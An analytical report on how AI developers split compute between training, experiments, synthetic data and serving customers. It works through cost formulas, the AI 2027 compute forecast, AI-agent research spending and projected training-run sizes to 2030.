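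Erdil started from the apparent coincidence that training a model and serving models for a year took about the same amount of computing. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers trained models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, each of which took about three times as much computing as a token of output, so training was equivalent to generating about 30 trillion tokens. Erdil's argument implies that the two amounts should be similar.

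### The simplest formula

Let *T* be spending on training, *i* spending on inference per query, *N* the number of queries and *B* the whole budget. Assume that each doubling of training adds the same amount of quality, and likewise each doubling of inference:

quality = *a* ln *T* + *b* ln *i*, where *T* + *N*·*i* = *B*

Whatever the developer does not spend on training it divides among the queries, so *i* = (*B* − *T*)/*N*. Substituting this gives

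quality = *a* ln *T* + *b* ln(*B* − *T*) − *b* ln *N*

The number of queries appears only in the last term, which training does not affect. Quality is highest where the gain from another dollar of training equals the loss from a dollar less of inference, which means *a*/*T* = *b*/(*B* − *T*). The best training share is therefore

*T*/*B* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

This share is the same for any budget and any number of queries. If queries double and the budget doesn't, the developer should halve the inference compute per query and keep training compute the same.

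Training should take half of the budget if ten times more training is worth as much as ten times more inference (*a* equals *b*), and two-thirds if it is worth as much as a hundred times more inference (*a* is twice *b*). Erdil checked the second case with a budget of 300 units. A developer that starts with 150 units each for training and inference can raise training by 26%, cut inference by 37% and get the same quality for 283 units. If it starts with 200 units for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to 315.

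The result applies to shares of spending and does not depend on prices. If inference becomes twice as expensive, the developer buys half as much and spends the same amount.

A split moderately far from the best one reduces quality only slightly. With equal exchange, a 70:30 split lowers quality as much as an 8% budget cut would. A 90:10 split is equivalent to losing 40% of the budget, and a 95:5 split to losing 56%. Amodei's argument against extreme shares relies on the same diminishing returns. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that raising training from 50% to 70% of the budget makes it only 1.4 times as large. The formula therefore gives good reason to avoid the extremes, but it can't explain why a developer would choose 40% over 60%.

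### Exchange rates for reasoning models

Erdil wrote before OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model". Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses the same two logarithms, describing accuracy as a function of *a* log(training) + *b* log(inference). The best split is unchanged as long as accuracy rises with that sum.

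But the guide counts inference in tokens, and a larger model uses more compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a widely used 2022 recipe for dividing a training budget between model size and data, model size grows with the square root of training compute. The extra compute needed per token therefore offsets part of the gain from more training. Measuring inference in compute instead of tokens reduces *a* to *a* − *b*/2 in the formula. If *a* and *b* were equal to begin with, the best training share drops from a half to a third.

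Estimates of the exchange rate also vary by the kind of training. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that 10 times more inference is equivalent to 3 to 10 times more pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. But according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he found that matching 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

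| Kind of training | Exchange | Best training share |
|---|---|---|
| General rule of thumb | 10× training for 10× inference | 50% |
| Training replaced by many filtered answers | 10× training for about 30× inference | 60% |
| Pre-training | 3× to 10× training for 10× inference | 50–67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000× training for 100× inference | 33% |

The last row has the weakest evidence. Ord based his main estimate on two panels of an OpenAI chart about o1. On a mathematics test, 100 times more inference raised the score from around 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from 33% to 66%. Epoch AI notes that the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axes. It also cites a newer training method that gained more than twice as much accuracy from each increase in compute as an older one, though at a much smaller scale. An improvement of that size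 would bring the best share for reinforcement learning back to half.

The exchange rate also depends on the task. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical case in which a model produces several answers and a scoring system picks one. In this case, generating more answers is a better use of compute than more training if the scoring is good and the task is easy, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Developers whose customers have hard problems therefore have more reason to put compute into training.

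*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer should train a model that will make many attempts at each problem. The researchers tested 106 models, all with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). With the same amount of computation per problem, a model of 37 million parameters could make 27 attempts, while one of 455 million could make two. On a word-prediction test, the small model, trained for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends, succeeded 49.9% of the time and the large one 27.3%. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so the result matters mainly where a correct answer is easy to recognise. The researchers fixed the training and inference budgets separately, so the experiment shows how to use each budget but not how to divide money between them.

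### If customers want a fixed amount of inference

Many queries, such as requests for a date or a translation, gain little from an hour of reasoning, but the simplest formula assumes that more inference always improves an answer. If every query instead needs a fixed amount of inference, serving grows with the number of queries and R&D gets the rest. A developer that uses 30 of its 100 units of compute for serving would have 70 left for R&D, or 40 if queries doubled.

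Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, studied a case between these two. They fixed both the quality of the model and the number of tokens customers would use over its lifetime, then looked for the model size that minimised total computing:

total FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served

A smaller model needs more training to reach the same quality as a larger one, but it uses less compute for each token it serves. The Chinchilla rule does not account for serving compute. The results imply the following serving shares.

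| Quality equal to a Chinchilla model of | Tokens served | Cheapest model | Saving | Serving share under the Chinchilla rule | Serving share with the cheapest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 7 billion parameters | 17% | 52% | 34% |
| 30 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 13.6 billion parameters | 28% | 68% | 43% |

In both cases, extra training prevents serving from dominating the compute budget, much as Erdil argued. But here the best split does depend on demand. With the exponents Sardana and colleagues use, ten times more demand justifies at most about six times more training, so the serving share keeps rising as demand grows.

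Prices matter here too. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach about 50% of their theoretical speed in training but only 1% when generating text. At a demand of 2 trillion tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model needs only 1.3% more FLOP than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest model of that quality.

The same holds when prices fall. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If customers wanted fixed amounts, serving costs would fall sharply unless the number of queries grew just as fast. Instead, OpenAI's inference spending roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025. New users explain some of this, but customers also seem to respond to lower prices by asking for more and harder work, which is closer to the simplest formula.

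### Limits to the exchange

Training can replace inference only up to a point. Epoch AI wrote in March 2025 that combining techniques typically allows this trade over a range of a few factors of ten. Past that range, a smaller model can't match a larger one however long it trains, or more attempts stop finding better answers. Erdil considered this limit the most plausible reason his conclusion could be wrong. A developer that had already used every method of reducing inference compute might still use most of its compute for serving.

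It is unclear how close developers are to that limit. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, one of them on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. The models showed no sign of a ceiling, but they improved more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs predicted, so the savings in the table above may be somewhat too high.

### Experiments

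The measured exchange rates compare inference with the training of one model and leave out experiments, which take most of R&D compute. If OpenAI's serving had only matched its final training runs in 2024, serving would have taken about 9% of the compute budget, not 26%. The equal-shares argument therefore does not show that R&D as a whole should take half.

The formula can include experiments as a third term, *e* ln *E*. The best shares are then in the proportion *a* : *e* : *b*. OpenAI's 2024 compute spending was about 7% final runs, 66% experiments and other R&D, and 26% serving. That split would be best only if ten times more R&D compute were worth about 600 times more inference, well beyond any of the rates above. The gap is probably there because experiments also improve later models, a benefit that a formula for a single model leaves out, though OpenAI may instead have spent too much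 on research.

Compute for final runs and compute for experiments can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to nearly double between 2024 and 2025. Exchange rates measured on final runs would not have reflected that growth.

### Paying for training first

As in Amodei's example of models as separate businesses, a growing company serves its current model while it trains a larger one, and both costs fall in the same year's accounts. Suppose each model's training costs as much as serving it does a year later, and training budgets grow by a factor *g* each year. Then

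R&D share of this year's budget = *g*/(1 + *g*)

Training takes 75% of compute if training budgets triple each year, 67% if they double and 50% if they stop growing. Slower growth can therefore raise serving's share from 25% to 50%, even if the best split for each model never changes.

Matching OpenAI's spending in this way changes Epoch AI's roughly even split for 2025. The R&D behind the models OpenAI sold that year took place largely in 2024, when R&D compute cost $5 billion. Set against more than $8 billion of serving in 2025, that is at most 38% of the total. (A one-year lag is only an approximation, since some of the models came out within months of the research.)

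The delay also makes training more expensive relative to serving. If investors want a 30% return over the year between training and sales, a dollar spent on training has to earn as much as $1.30 spent on serving. With equal exchange, that lowers the best training share from 50% to 43%. Training is also riskier, because developers choose a model's size before they know how many people will use it. Erdil and Sardana et al. both assume that developers can predict demand.

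### R&D as a fixed cost

The simplest formula also assumes a fixed budget. In practice, customers pay for most serving, and every sale adds to that budget. Many economists and investors therefore see R&D as a fixed cost, like the cost of designing a car, and serving as a cost that grows with sales.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could change the economy, describes a trained model as "non-rival", meaning that any number of copies can run at once without more training, though each use needs its own inference. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) concludes that for a model with millions of users, inference eventually costs far more in total than training. It also says, citing Epoch AI, that inference already made up over 60% of major providers' computing in early 2025, though Epoch AI's own estimate for OpenAI that year is about half.

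If R&D costs *F* and serving costs *c* per dollar of revenue *R*, then

serving share = *cR*/(*F* + *cR*)

If a developer spends $10 billion on R&D and 30 cents on serving per dollar of revenue, serving makes up 23% of the combined spending at $10 billion of revenue and 75% at $100 billion.

Prices offer weak evidence for this view. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares 18 models and finds that a 1% higher training cost goes with a 0.43% higher price for inference. It attributes this to developers spreading the fixed cost over more users. But models that cost more to train are often larger and so cost more to run, which could produce the same pattern. Training cost also explains only 22% of the variation in price.

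A more basic problem with holding *F* constant is that an improvement is worth more to a company with more customers, because it improves every copy of the model. Epoch AI represents this by making output proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, where *I* is total inference and *c* is about 1. The best training share is then *c*/(1 + *c*), or about half, at any scale, and doubling both training and inference roughly quadruples output. On these assumptions, even a monopolist would raise its R&D budget in line with its sales, as long as there was demand for better models.

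### How competition raises the fixed cost

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei predicted that competition would also push companies to keep raising their research budgets. He still expected them to make a profit, because building a frontier model is so expensive that only three or four companies are likely to survive, and a market with so few sellers doesn't drive profits to zero.

A standard contest model shows how large those budgets could be. Suppose *n* identical developers compete, and each one's share of the market's gross profit equals its share of total R&D spending. Each developer raises R&D until another dollar brings in exactly one more dollar of gross profit. In equilibrium,

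R&D = gross profit × (*n* − 1)/*n*

Three developers would each spend two-thirds of their gross profit on R&D. At a 70% gross margin, that is 47 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 30 cents for serving, so serving makes up 39% of the two combined. This share doesn't depend on the size of the market, but with two developers it would be 46%.

The result depends on how strongly customers react to better models. *Power Couple?* (2026), which models AI developers' demand for energy, finds that competition can reduce the revenue gained from each further improvement in a model. If customers in the contest model reacted half as strongly, three developers would spend only a third of their gross profit on R&D, and the serving share would be 56%.

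Easy imitation could also weaken a leading developer's incentive to spend on research. A rival can skip some of the research by training its model on a leading model's output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that this reduces the compute a rival needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It also notes that people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. If ordinary customers can barely tell the difference, a leader earns little from them by spending more on research. Yet a leader that wants to keep its margins despite imitation must release new models more often.

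Epoch AI expects that once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's AI computing, their growth will depend on how fast the world can make more chips. Their R&D compute could then grow only at that slower pace, unless they took capacity from serving. Slower growth would bring the split in their accounts closer to the one that suits each model.

### Observations that would settle the question

A rising serving share is poor evidence that R&D is a fixed cost, because slower growth would also raise that share. R&D compute as a share of gross profit is a better measure. It should keep falling as sales grow if R&D is a fixed cost, but level off once growth steadies if competition determines R&D spending.

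Anthropic's accounts so far give mixed evidence for the fixed-cost view. In 2025 it spent more than twice its gross profit on R&D compute. Assuming a gross margin of 70%, this spending fell to about 26% of gross profit in the second quarter of 2026, as the fixed-cost view predicts. But capacity was short at the time, and the share rose to about 40% when Anthropic rented more in the third quarter, which suggests that the shortage had been limiting its research. Dylan Patel also said in 2026 that developers were moving compute from inference to R&D. OpenAI's February forecast fits the fixed-cost view, with R&D compute falling in 2030 while revenue grows by half, but these are planned figures.

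Data on how long models keep earning money would also help. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so its R&D is closer to a running cost than to a one-off investment. If customers were content to use the same model for two or three years, a developer could spread the same R&D spending over far more sales.

The clearest test would be a change in competition without a similar change in demand. If a leading developer stopped competing and the others cut their research spending while their sales kept growing, rivalry must have been driving much of that spending. If they kept spending as much on research as before, the better explanation would be that a larger business gains more from each improvement.

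## Scenarios in which AI systems doing research use most of the compute

If AI systems take over AI research, a developer will use a lot of inference that brings in no revenue, and the number of experiments it can run will no longer depend on how many people it can hire. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional leading company that automates its research during 2027 and has artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by the end of that year.

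### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how such a company, modeled on OpenAI, would divide its compute. The table gives the estimated shares in percent.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Synthetic data | 20 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
| Experiments | 4 | 6 | 14 | 35 |
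| Running AI researchers | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Serving customers | 33 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total computing, in millions of H100 equivalents | 0.25 | 4 | 7 | 15 |

Dean calls these shares a best guess, not an informed forecast. His summary puts customers' share at 20%, which matches the share for the start of 2027, not the end.

In the story, the company stops large pre-training runs in 2027 and keeps improving a model it trained in 2026, so training runs need few additional chips and their share falls. Improving the model takes a lot of synthetic data. Running AI researchers takes only 6% of the compute, which supports about 300,000 copies early in the year and 600,000 by the end. Dean doesn't assign them more because additional copies would only wait for chips to test their ideas on. Experiments get most of the freed compute. Customers get less because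 the company delays releasing its best models and uses them for its own research.

The scenario's starting split for 2024 is doubtful. To explain the 40% for training runs, Dean describes 100,000 H100s running for four months on pre-training and two and a half on reinforcement learning. That is only about 22% of the chip time he gives OpenAI for the year. If the other 18 percentage points went to experiments, their share in 2024 was 22%, not 4%. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up only 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year, which also suggests much more experimentation. The shift towards experiments in the scenario may therefore be much smaller than the table suggests.

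### More computing for customers, but a smaller share

Dean expects the company's total computing to grow 60-fold between 2024 and the last quarter of 2027. The share used to serve customers falls by a factor of about 2.5, so the computing that serves them still grows about 24-fold, to nearly 2 million H100 equivalents. Spending on that computing grows only 11-fold, from $1.8 billion in 2024 to about $20 billion in 2027, because Dean expects computing to become cheaper. In the last quarter of 2027, the number of chips serving customers falls by about a tenth, while the number running experiments rises by over 50%.

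The low share of compute for serving customers also depends on very high margins. Dean projects $140 billion of revenue in 2027, so serving costs of $20 billion would mean a gross margin of 86%. At a 70% margin, serving would cost $42 billion, or 35% of the roughly $120 billion the company spends on compute that year. That is about twice the share in the scenario.

Spending has so far exceeded the scenario's. Dean has the company spending $30 billion on compute in 2026, while OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion. OpenAI's February forecast implies a serving share of 31% for 2026, close to Dean's 28%. Anthropic's was probably higher, at about 53% if its gross margin was 70%. The scenario's big shift comes in 2027, when its serving share averages about 17%, compared with the 30% implied by OpenAI's forecast.

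### How much AI OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. The paper counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. A second OpenAI paper with the same main title, dated 18 November 2026, put the median at $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

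Average use is well above the median because a few people use far more than the rest. If $23,000 is the 90th percentile and use follows a log-normal distribution, a common shape for lopsided data, the average is almost five times the median. The table compares the two for an assumed staff of 2,000 working 250 days a year. It counts 48 cents of computing cost per dollar of use, based on OpenAI's forecast gross margin of 52%. The 48-cent figure is probably too high, since many customers pay less than list price.

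| | Everyone at the median | Allowing for heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Use per person per day | $2,400 | ~$11,400 |
| Yearly use at list prices | $1.2 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Yearly cost of the computing | $0.6 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Share of planned 2026 R&D compute ($32 billion) | 2% | 9% |
| Share of 2026 compute budget ($50 billion) | 1% | 5% |

The scenario's 4% for running AI researchers in 2026 falls within this range. But the table extends the latest daily rate over a whole year, and use was much lower for most of 2026, so the actual share for the year will be smaller.

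Growth at the recent rate would soon make AI systems doing research a major expense. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis of Epoch AI data, found a pace that fits the rise from $600 to $2,400. The cost would pass 6% of OpenAI's 2027 compute budget, which is about $92 billion in the reconstruction of its February forecast, after between one and a little over three more doublings. Four doublings would take it to between $9 billion and $44 billion a year, or 14% to 67% of the R&D compute planned for 2027. Well before the cost reached the upper figure, OpenAI would have to ration its agents, run them more cheaply, or give up experiments to pay for them.

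There are still far fewer agents than in the scenario. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, of work for each day a person worked. For 2,000 people, that equals about 2,000 agents running around the clock.

### Are experiments the bottleneck?

Most ideas for improving a model need to be tested, which takes chips. If a developer can employ a hundred times as many researchers but has the same number of chips, most of their ideas will have to wait to be tested. An extra chip for experiments then becomes more valuable.

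How far this raises experiments' share of spending depends on how easily researchers and experiments can replace each other. A common simple formula is

progress = √(researchers × experiment compute)

Here, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and each chip is ten times as productive. The best split of spending between researchers and experiments is still half and half, however cheap the researchers become. Experiments take a growing share as researchers get cheaper only if researchers are a poorer substitute for chips than assumed here. In the extreme case, every researcher needs a fixed amount of experiment compute. At the end of 2027, Dean's company spends about six times as much on experiments as on running AI researchers. If those researchers then cost half as much to run but needed the same experiments, it would spend nearly twelve times as much on experiments.

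OpenAI's experience gives the bottleneck argument some support. The company describes compute as a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and their use of chips for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the decline, so researchers had other work waiting for the chips. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the supply of compute had grown too, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed to the increase.

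Research has sped up much less than the use of agents has grown. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In the scenario, AI speeds up research fourfold by early 2027, although the two measures are not quite the same because Anthropic also had more compute than a year before.

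A shortage of chips may explain the gap, but human judgment may be just as scarce. At OpenAI, people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

Past progress also gives some reason to doubt the bottleneck. Frontier training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so those chips can run fewer experiments near the size of the largest runs, yet progress has not obviously slowed. But the leading developers' compute budgets have grown with their training runs. With half the compute of its largest run, a developer can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of that run's size.

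### Choosing better experiments

The main counter-argument is that good researchers need fewer experiments. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) describes "research taste" as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. If AI systems develop better taste than people, automating research would ease the shortage of experiment compute as well as worsen it.

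*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems, including selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them on one H100 for up to 40 hours. Human experts, 24 in total, worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each problem is the standard. A model that reaches the best human score in half the chip time has a compute multiplier of 2.

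Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, regardless of the compute they used, have improved more slowly, and that improvement has not sped up.

These problems are easier to experiment on than most frontier research because they fit on one chip and give quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The benchmark also does not test the choice of which problems to work on. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature.

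If a multiplier of 2.3 carried over to frontier research, a developer could get the same results with less than half of its experiment compute. A company that would otherwise use 35% of its compute for experiments could cut that share to about 15%. It could instead keep using the same chips for experiments and do more than twice as much research, which is more likely if rivals have similar models. Dean's forecast assumes something like this, since experiments reach 35% just when the AI researchers have become better than any human. Although better taste is strong evidence that research can speed up on a given supply of chips, it is weak evidence that experiments will use a smaller share of them.

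Better judgment can also require more inference. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which raised its compute efficiency by 38% and the total cost by 53%. The efficiency gain is uncertain, with a confidence interval from a 14% loss to a 118% gain. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which at most $100 was for the H100 and the rest for running the AI agents. The trade would be more attractive for experiments that occupied thousands of chips, because even a lot of extra thinking would cost little compared with the chips.

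### Later dates for the same shift

The people who wrote the scenario now expect superintelligence later. Their AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, has a median date of mid-2030 under the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, chose in August 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate of how fast taste improves into the model, which moved the median to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that the parts of taste they did not measure improve equally fast. If the split of compute between uses depends on what AI can do, Dean's shares for the end of 2027 would apply to some time between late 2028 and mid-2030 instead.

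The shift could also be more gradual than in the scenario. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI's contribution to its own development is not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger. Jaffe and Sherburn added better experimental taste to this model and found that progress could sustain itself under most of its assumptions, but only if AI directed all of the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, acceleration would not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of research spending.

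### Inference without customers

In Dean's forecast, inference remains about half of all compute even as serving shrinks to a small share. The table counts half of post-training as inference because reinforcement learning involves inference. All figures are percentages of the company's compute.

| Kind of inference | 2024 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33 | 13 |
| Synthetic data, AI researchers and monitoring | 23 | 32 |
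| Half of post-training | 8 | ~10 |
| Total inference | 64 | ~55 |

Serving falls from about half of inference to a quarter. Many experiments also involve running models. If half of experiment compute is counted as inference, inference's share of all compute in late 2027 rises to about 72%, while serving's share stays at 13%. A forecast that inference will take 60% or 70% of a developer's compute can therefore be correct even if very little of that compute serves customers.

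Regular reports on how developers use their compute would help tell these cases apart. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three measures for the public to track. To test the scenario, the reports would have to count the compute used for AI researchers and synthetic data separately from the compute used to serve customers. Chip purchases would not show this split if, as Dean expects, AI researchers run mostly on specialised inference chips, because a developer might also buy those chips to serve customers.

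## What the budgets imply for the size of training runs

A developer's R&D budget limits the size of its largest training run, but the run is well below that limit because most of the budget goes to other things. Estimating the run's size also requires the share of R&D compute used for it, the hourly price of a chip, and the number of useful operations the chip performs per hour.

### From dollars to FLOP

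The conversion fits on one line:

largest run = R&D compute × share in the largest run ÷ price per chip-hour × useful FLOP per chip-hour

In February 2026, OpenAI forecast spending $121 billion on R&D compute in 2028. If 10% of that went into one training run, the run would cost $12.1 billion, enough to rent Nvidia H100s for about 6 billion chip-hours at $2 an hour each. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common precision for training. If it reaches 40% of that speed in practice (40% utilisation), it performs about 1.4×10¹⁸ operations an hour. The run would therefore use about 9×10²⁷ operations (FLOP).

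On these assumptions, each billion dollars buys about 7×10²⁶ FLOP. Finishing the 2028 run in three months would take 2.8 million H100s, over a million more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

The $2 price is fairly close to what OpenAI has paid. In 2025, OpenAI paid roughly $13 billion per gigawatt for cloud computing. If all that capacity had been H100s, at 1,450 watts each, the price would have been $2.15 per chip-hour. If it had all been the newer GB200s, the same amount of computing would have cost $1.24. OpenAI used a mixture, so $2 may be a little high.

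GPT-4.5 offers a check on the calculation. Applying the formula to 10% of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute gives 3.6×10²⁶ FLOP. This is within the range of 1.2×10²⁶ to 5.6×10²⁶ FLOP that follows from Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4.5's chips and training time, at 40% utilisation. The check is partly circular, because Epoch AI used the same chip counts to estimate that final training runs took about 10% of R&D compute.

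### The share matters most

Halving the budget, the share or the utilisation halves the size of the run, and so does doubling the price. The input with the widest plausible range therefore matters most. The table shows the 2028 example with one input changed at a time.

| Input | Unfavourable value | Favourable value | Size of the run in FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $90 billion | $150 billion | 6.4×10²⁷ to 1.1×10²⁸ | 1.7 |
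| Share in the largest run | 5% | 25% | 4.3×10²⁷ to 2.2×10²⁸ | 5 |
| Price per H100-hour | $3 | $1.50 | 5.7×10²⁷ to 1.1×10²⁸ | 2 |
| Utilisation | 15% | 50% | 3.2×10²⁷ to 1.1×10²⁸ | 3.3 |

The run shrinks to 8×10²⁶ FLOP if all four inputs take their unfavourable values and grows to 4.5×10²⁸ FLOP, more than fifty times as much, if all four take their favourable values.

The largest run's share of the research budget has the widest range, partly because the evidence is thin and partly because the developer can choose it. OpenAI's 10% in 2024 covered the final runs of several models, so its largest run took less than 10%. MiniMax's 23% also covered several models. But a developer could still spend a quarter of its research budget on one model.

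The second factor is utilisation. A rate of 40% is above the range that Denain and Wu assume even for ordinary training, and training that involves a lot of reinforcement learning yields even fewer operations for the same money.

If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year from 2026, in line with the historical trend, the 2028 run grows from 9×10²⁷ to about 1.5×10²⁸ FLOP. Less precise arithmetic would also raise the count. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about computing trends on the forum LessWrong, notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that chips have usually performed 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and that Nvidia's new Rubin chips perform them 4.4 times as fast. A developer that trains in 8-bit can therefore report many more operations for the same chip time. The estimates below are in 16-bit operations unless they come from another source.

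### Epoch AI's trend to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) projects the size of training runs from past runs instead of budgets. The compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest models of 2030 will take about 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI also says they will use 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models of 2025. If the 2025 figure is 2×10²⁶ FLOP, which is within the range for GPT-4.5, the 2030 figure is 2×10²⁹, so the trend is best read as a range from 10²⁹ to 2×10²⁹ FLOP.

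Most of the past growth in the size of training runs came from using more chips at once, with longer runs and faster chips contributing less. Epoch AI doubts that runs will get much longer, since a model that trains for too long risks being overtaken by one that started later with better chips and algorithms. According to recent reports, frontier runs last around two months.

The power needed for the largest training run has grown 2.1-fold a year and at that rate would reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030. That is roughly what all the world's AI chips needed at the start of 2026, going by The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Performing 10²⁹ operations with that much power would require a fairly large gain in chip efficiency. Ten gigawatts of GB200s would perform only about 3.7×10²⁸ operations in three months at 40% utilisation, so chips would have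 to become 2.7 times as efficient. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.75 from the H100 to the GB200, and two more gains of that size would be enough.

Epoch AI expects the cluster for such a run to cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the same figure in its median scenario, in which training compute grows 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, progress disappoints, developers finish the clusters already under construction, and the largest one in 2030 costs $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, the largest costs $1 trillion. The three scenarios share the same assumptions about chip prices and the length of runs, so if $200 billion corresponds to 10²⁹ FLOP, the other two amounts correspond to about 1.5×10²⁸ and 5×10²⁹. Epoch AI lowered its original investment figures for the median and aggressive scenarios after adding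 up the power that all the projected runs would need in 2030 and finding the total unreasonable.

### Building a cluster and using it once

The $200 billion is the price of chips, servers and networking equipment that will last for years and can train many models or serve customers. A developer that rents the cluster for a three-month training run pays for only a small part of its life, so the trend doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's forecast of less than $100 billion for all R&D compute in 2030.

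How small is open to dispute. The table gives three estimates of the cost of one three-month run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and compares each with the $97 billion in the reconstruction of OpenAI's February forecast.

| Method | Cost of the run | Share of OpenAI's 2030 R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| Spread the $200 billion over five years and count three months | $10 billion | 10% |
| Use 10 gigawatts for three months at OpenAI's 2025 price | ~$33 billion | 34% |
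| Pay $2 per H100-hour in 2026, with 30% more computing per dollar each year after that | ~$49 billion | 51% |

The first estimate is too low. It leaves out electricity, buildings, idle time and the cloud company's profit. It also implies that a gigawatt of equipment costs $20 billion, whereas the debt behind Anthropic's lease of Google chips works out at up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's own cost trend also points to a higher figure. It starts at hundreds of millions of dollars to train a frontier model in 2025 and grows about 2.5-fold a year. A starting cost of $300 million would reach $29 billion in 2030, although *AI in 2030* says only that a model would cost "billions".

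The third estimate may be too high, since OpenAI was already paying less than $2 for some of its computing in 2025. The most likely cost seems to be $30 billion to $50 billion, which is between a third and a half of what OpenAI planned to spend on R&D compute that year.

### Can the trend and the budget both hold?

The budgets can cover the projected training runs until about 2029. The next table assumes that runs grow 4.6-fold a year to reach 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, and compares each year's run with what OpenAI's R&D compute budget would buy. It uses the third and most expensive costing method.

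| Year | R&D compute, billions of dollars | Run at a 10% share | Run on the trend | Share the trend requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 | 2.3×10²⁷ | 2.2×10²⁶ | 1% |
| 2027 | 65 | 6.0×10²⁷ | 1.0×10²⁷ | 2% |
| 2028 | 121 | 1.5×10²⁸ | 4.7×10²⁷ | 3% |
| 2029 | ~125 | 2.0×10²⁸ | 2.2×10²⁸ | 11% |
| 2030 | ~97 | 2.0×10²⁸ | 1.0×10²⁹ | 51% |

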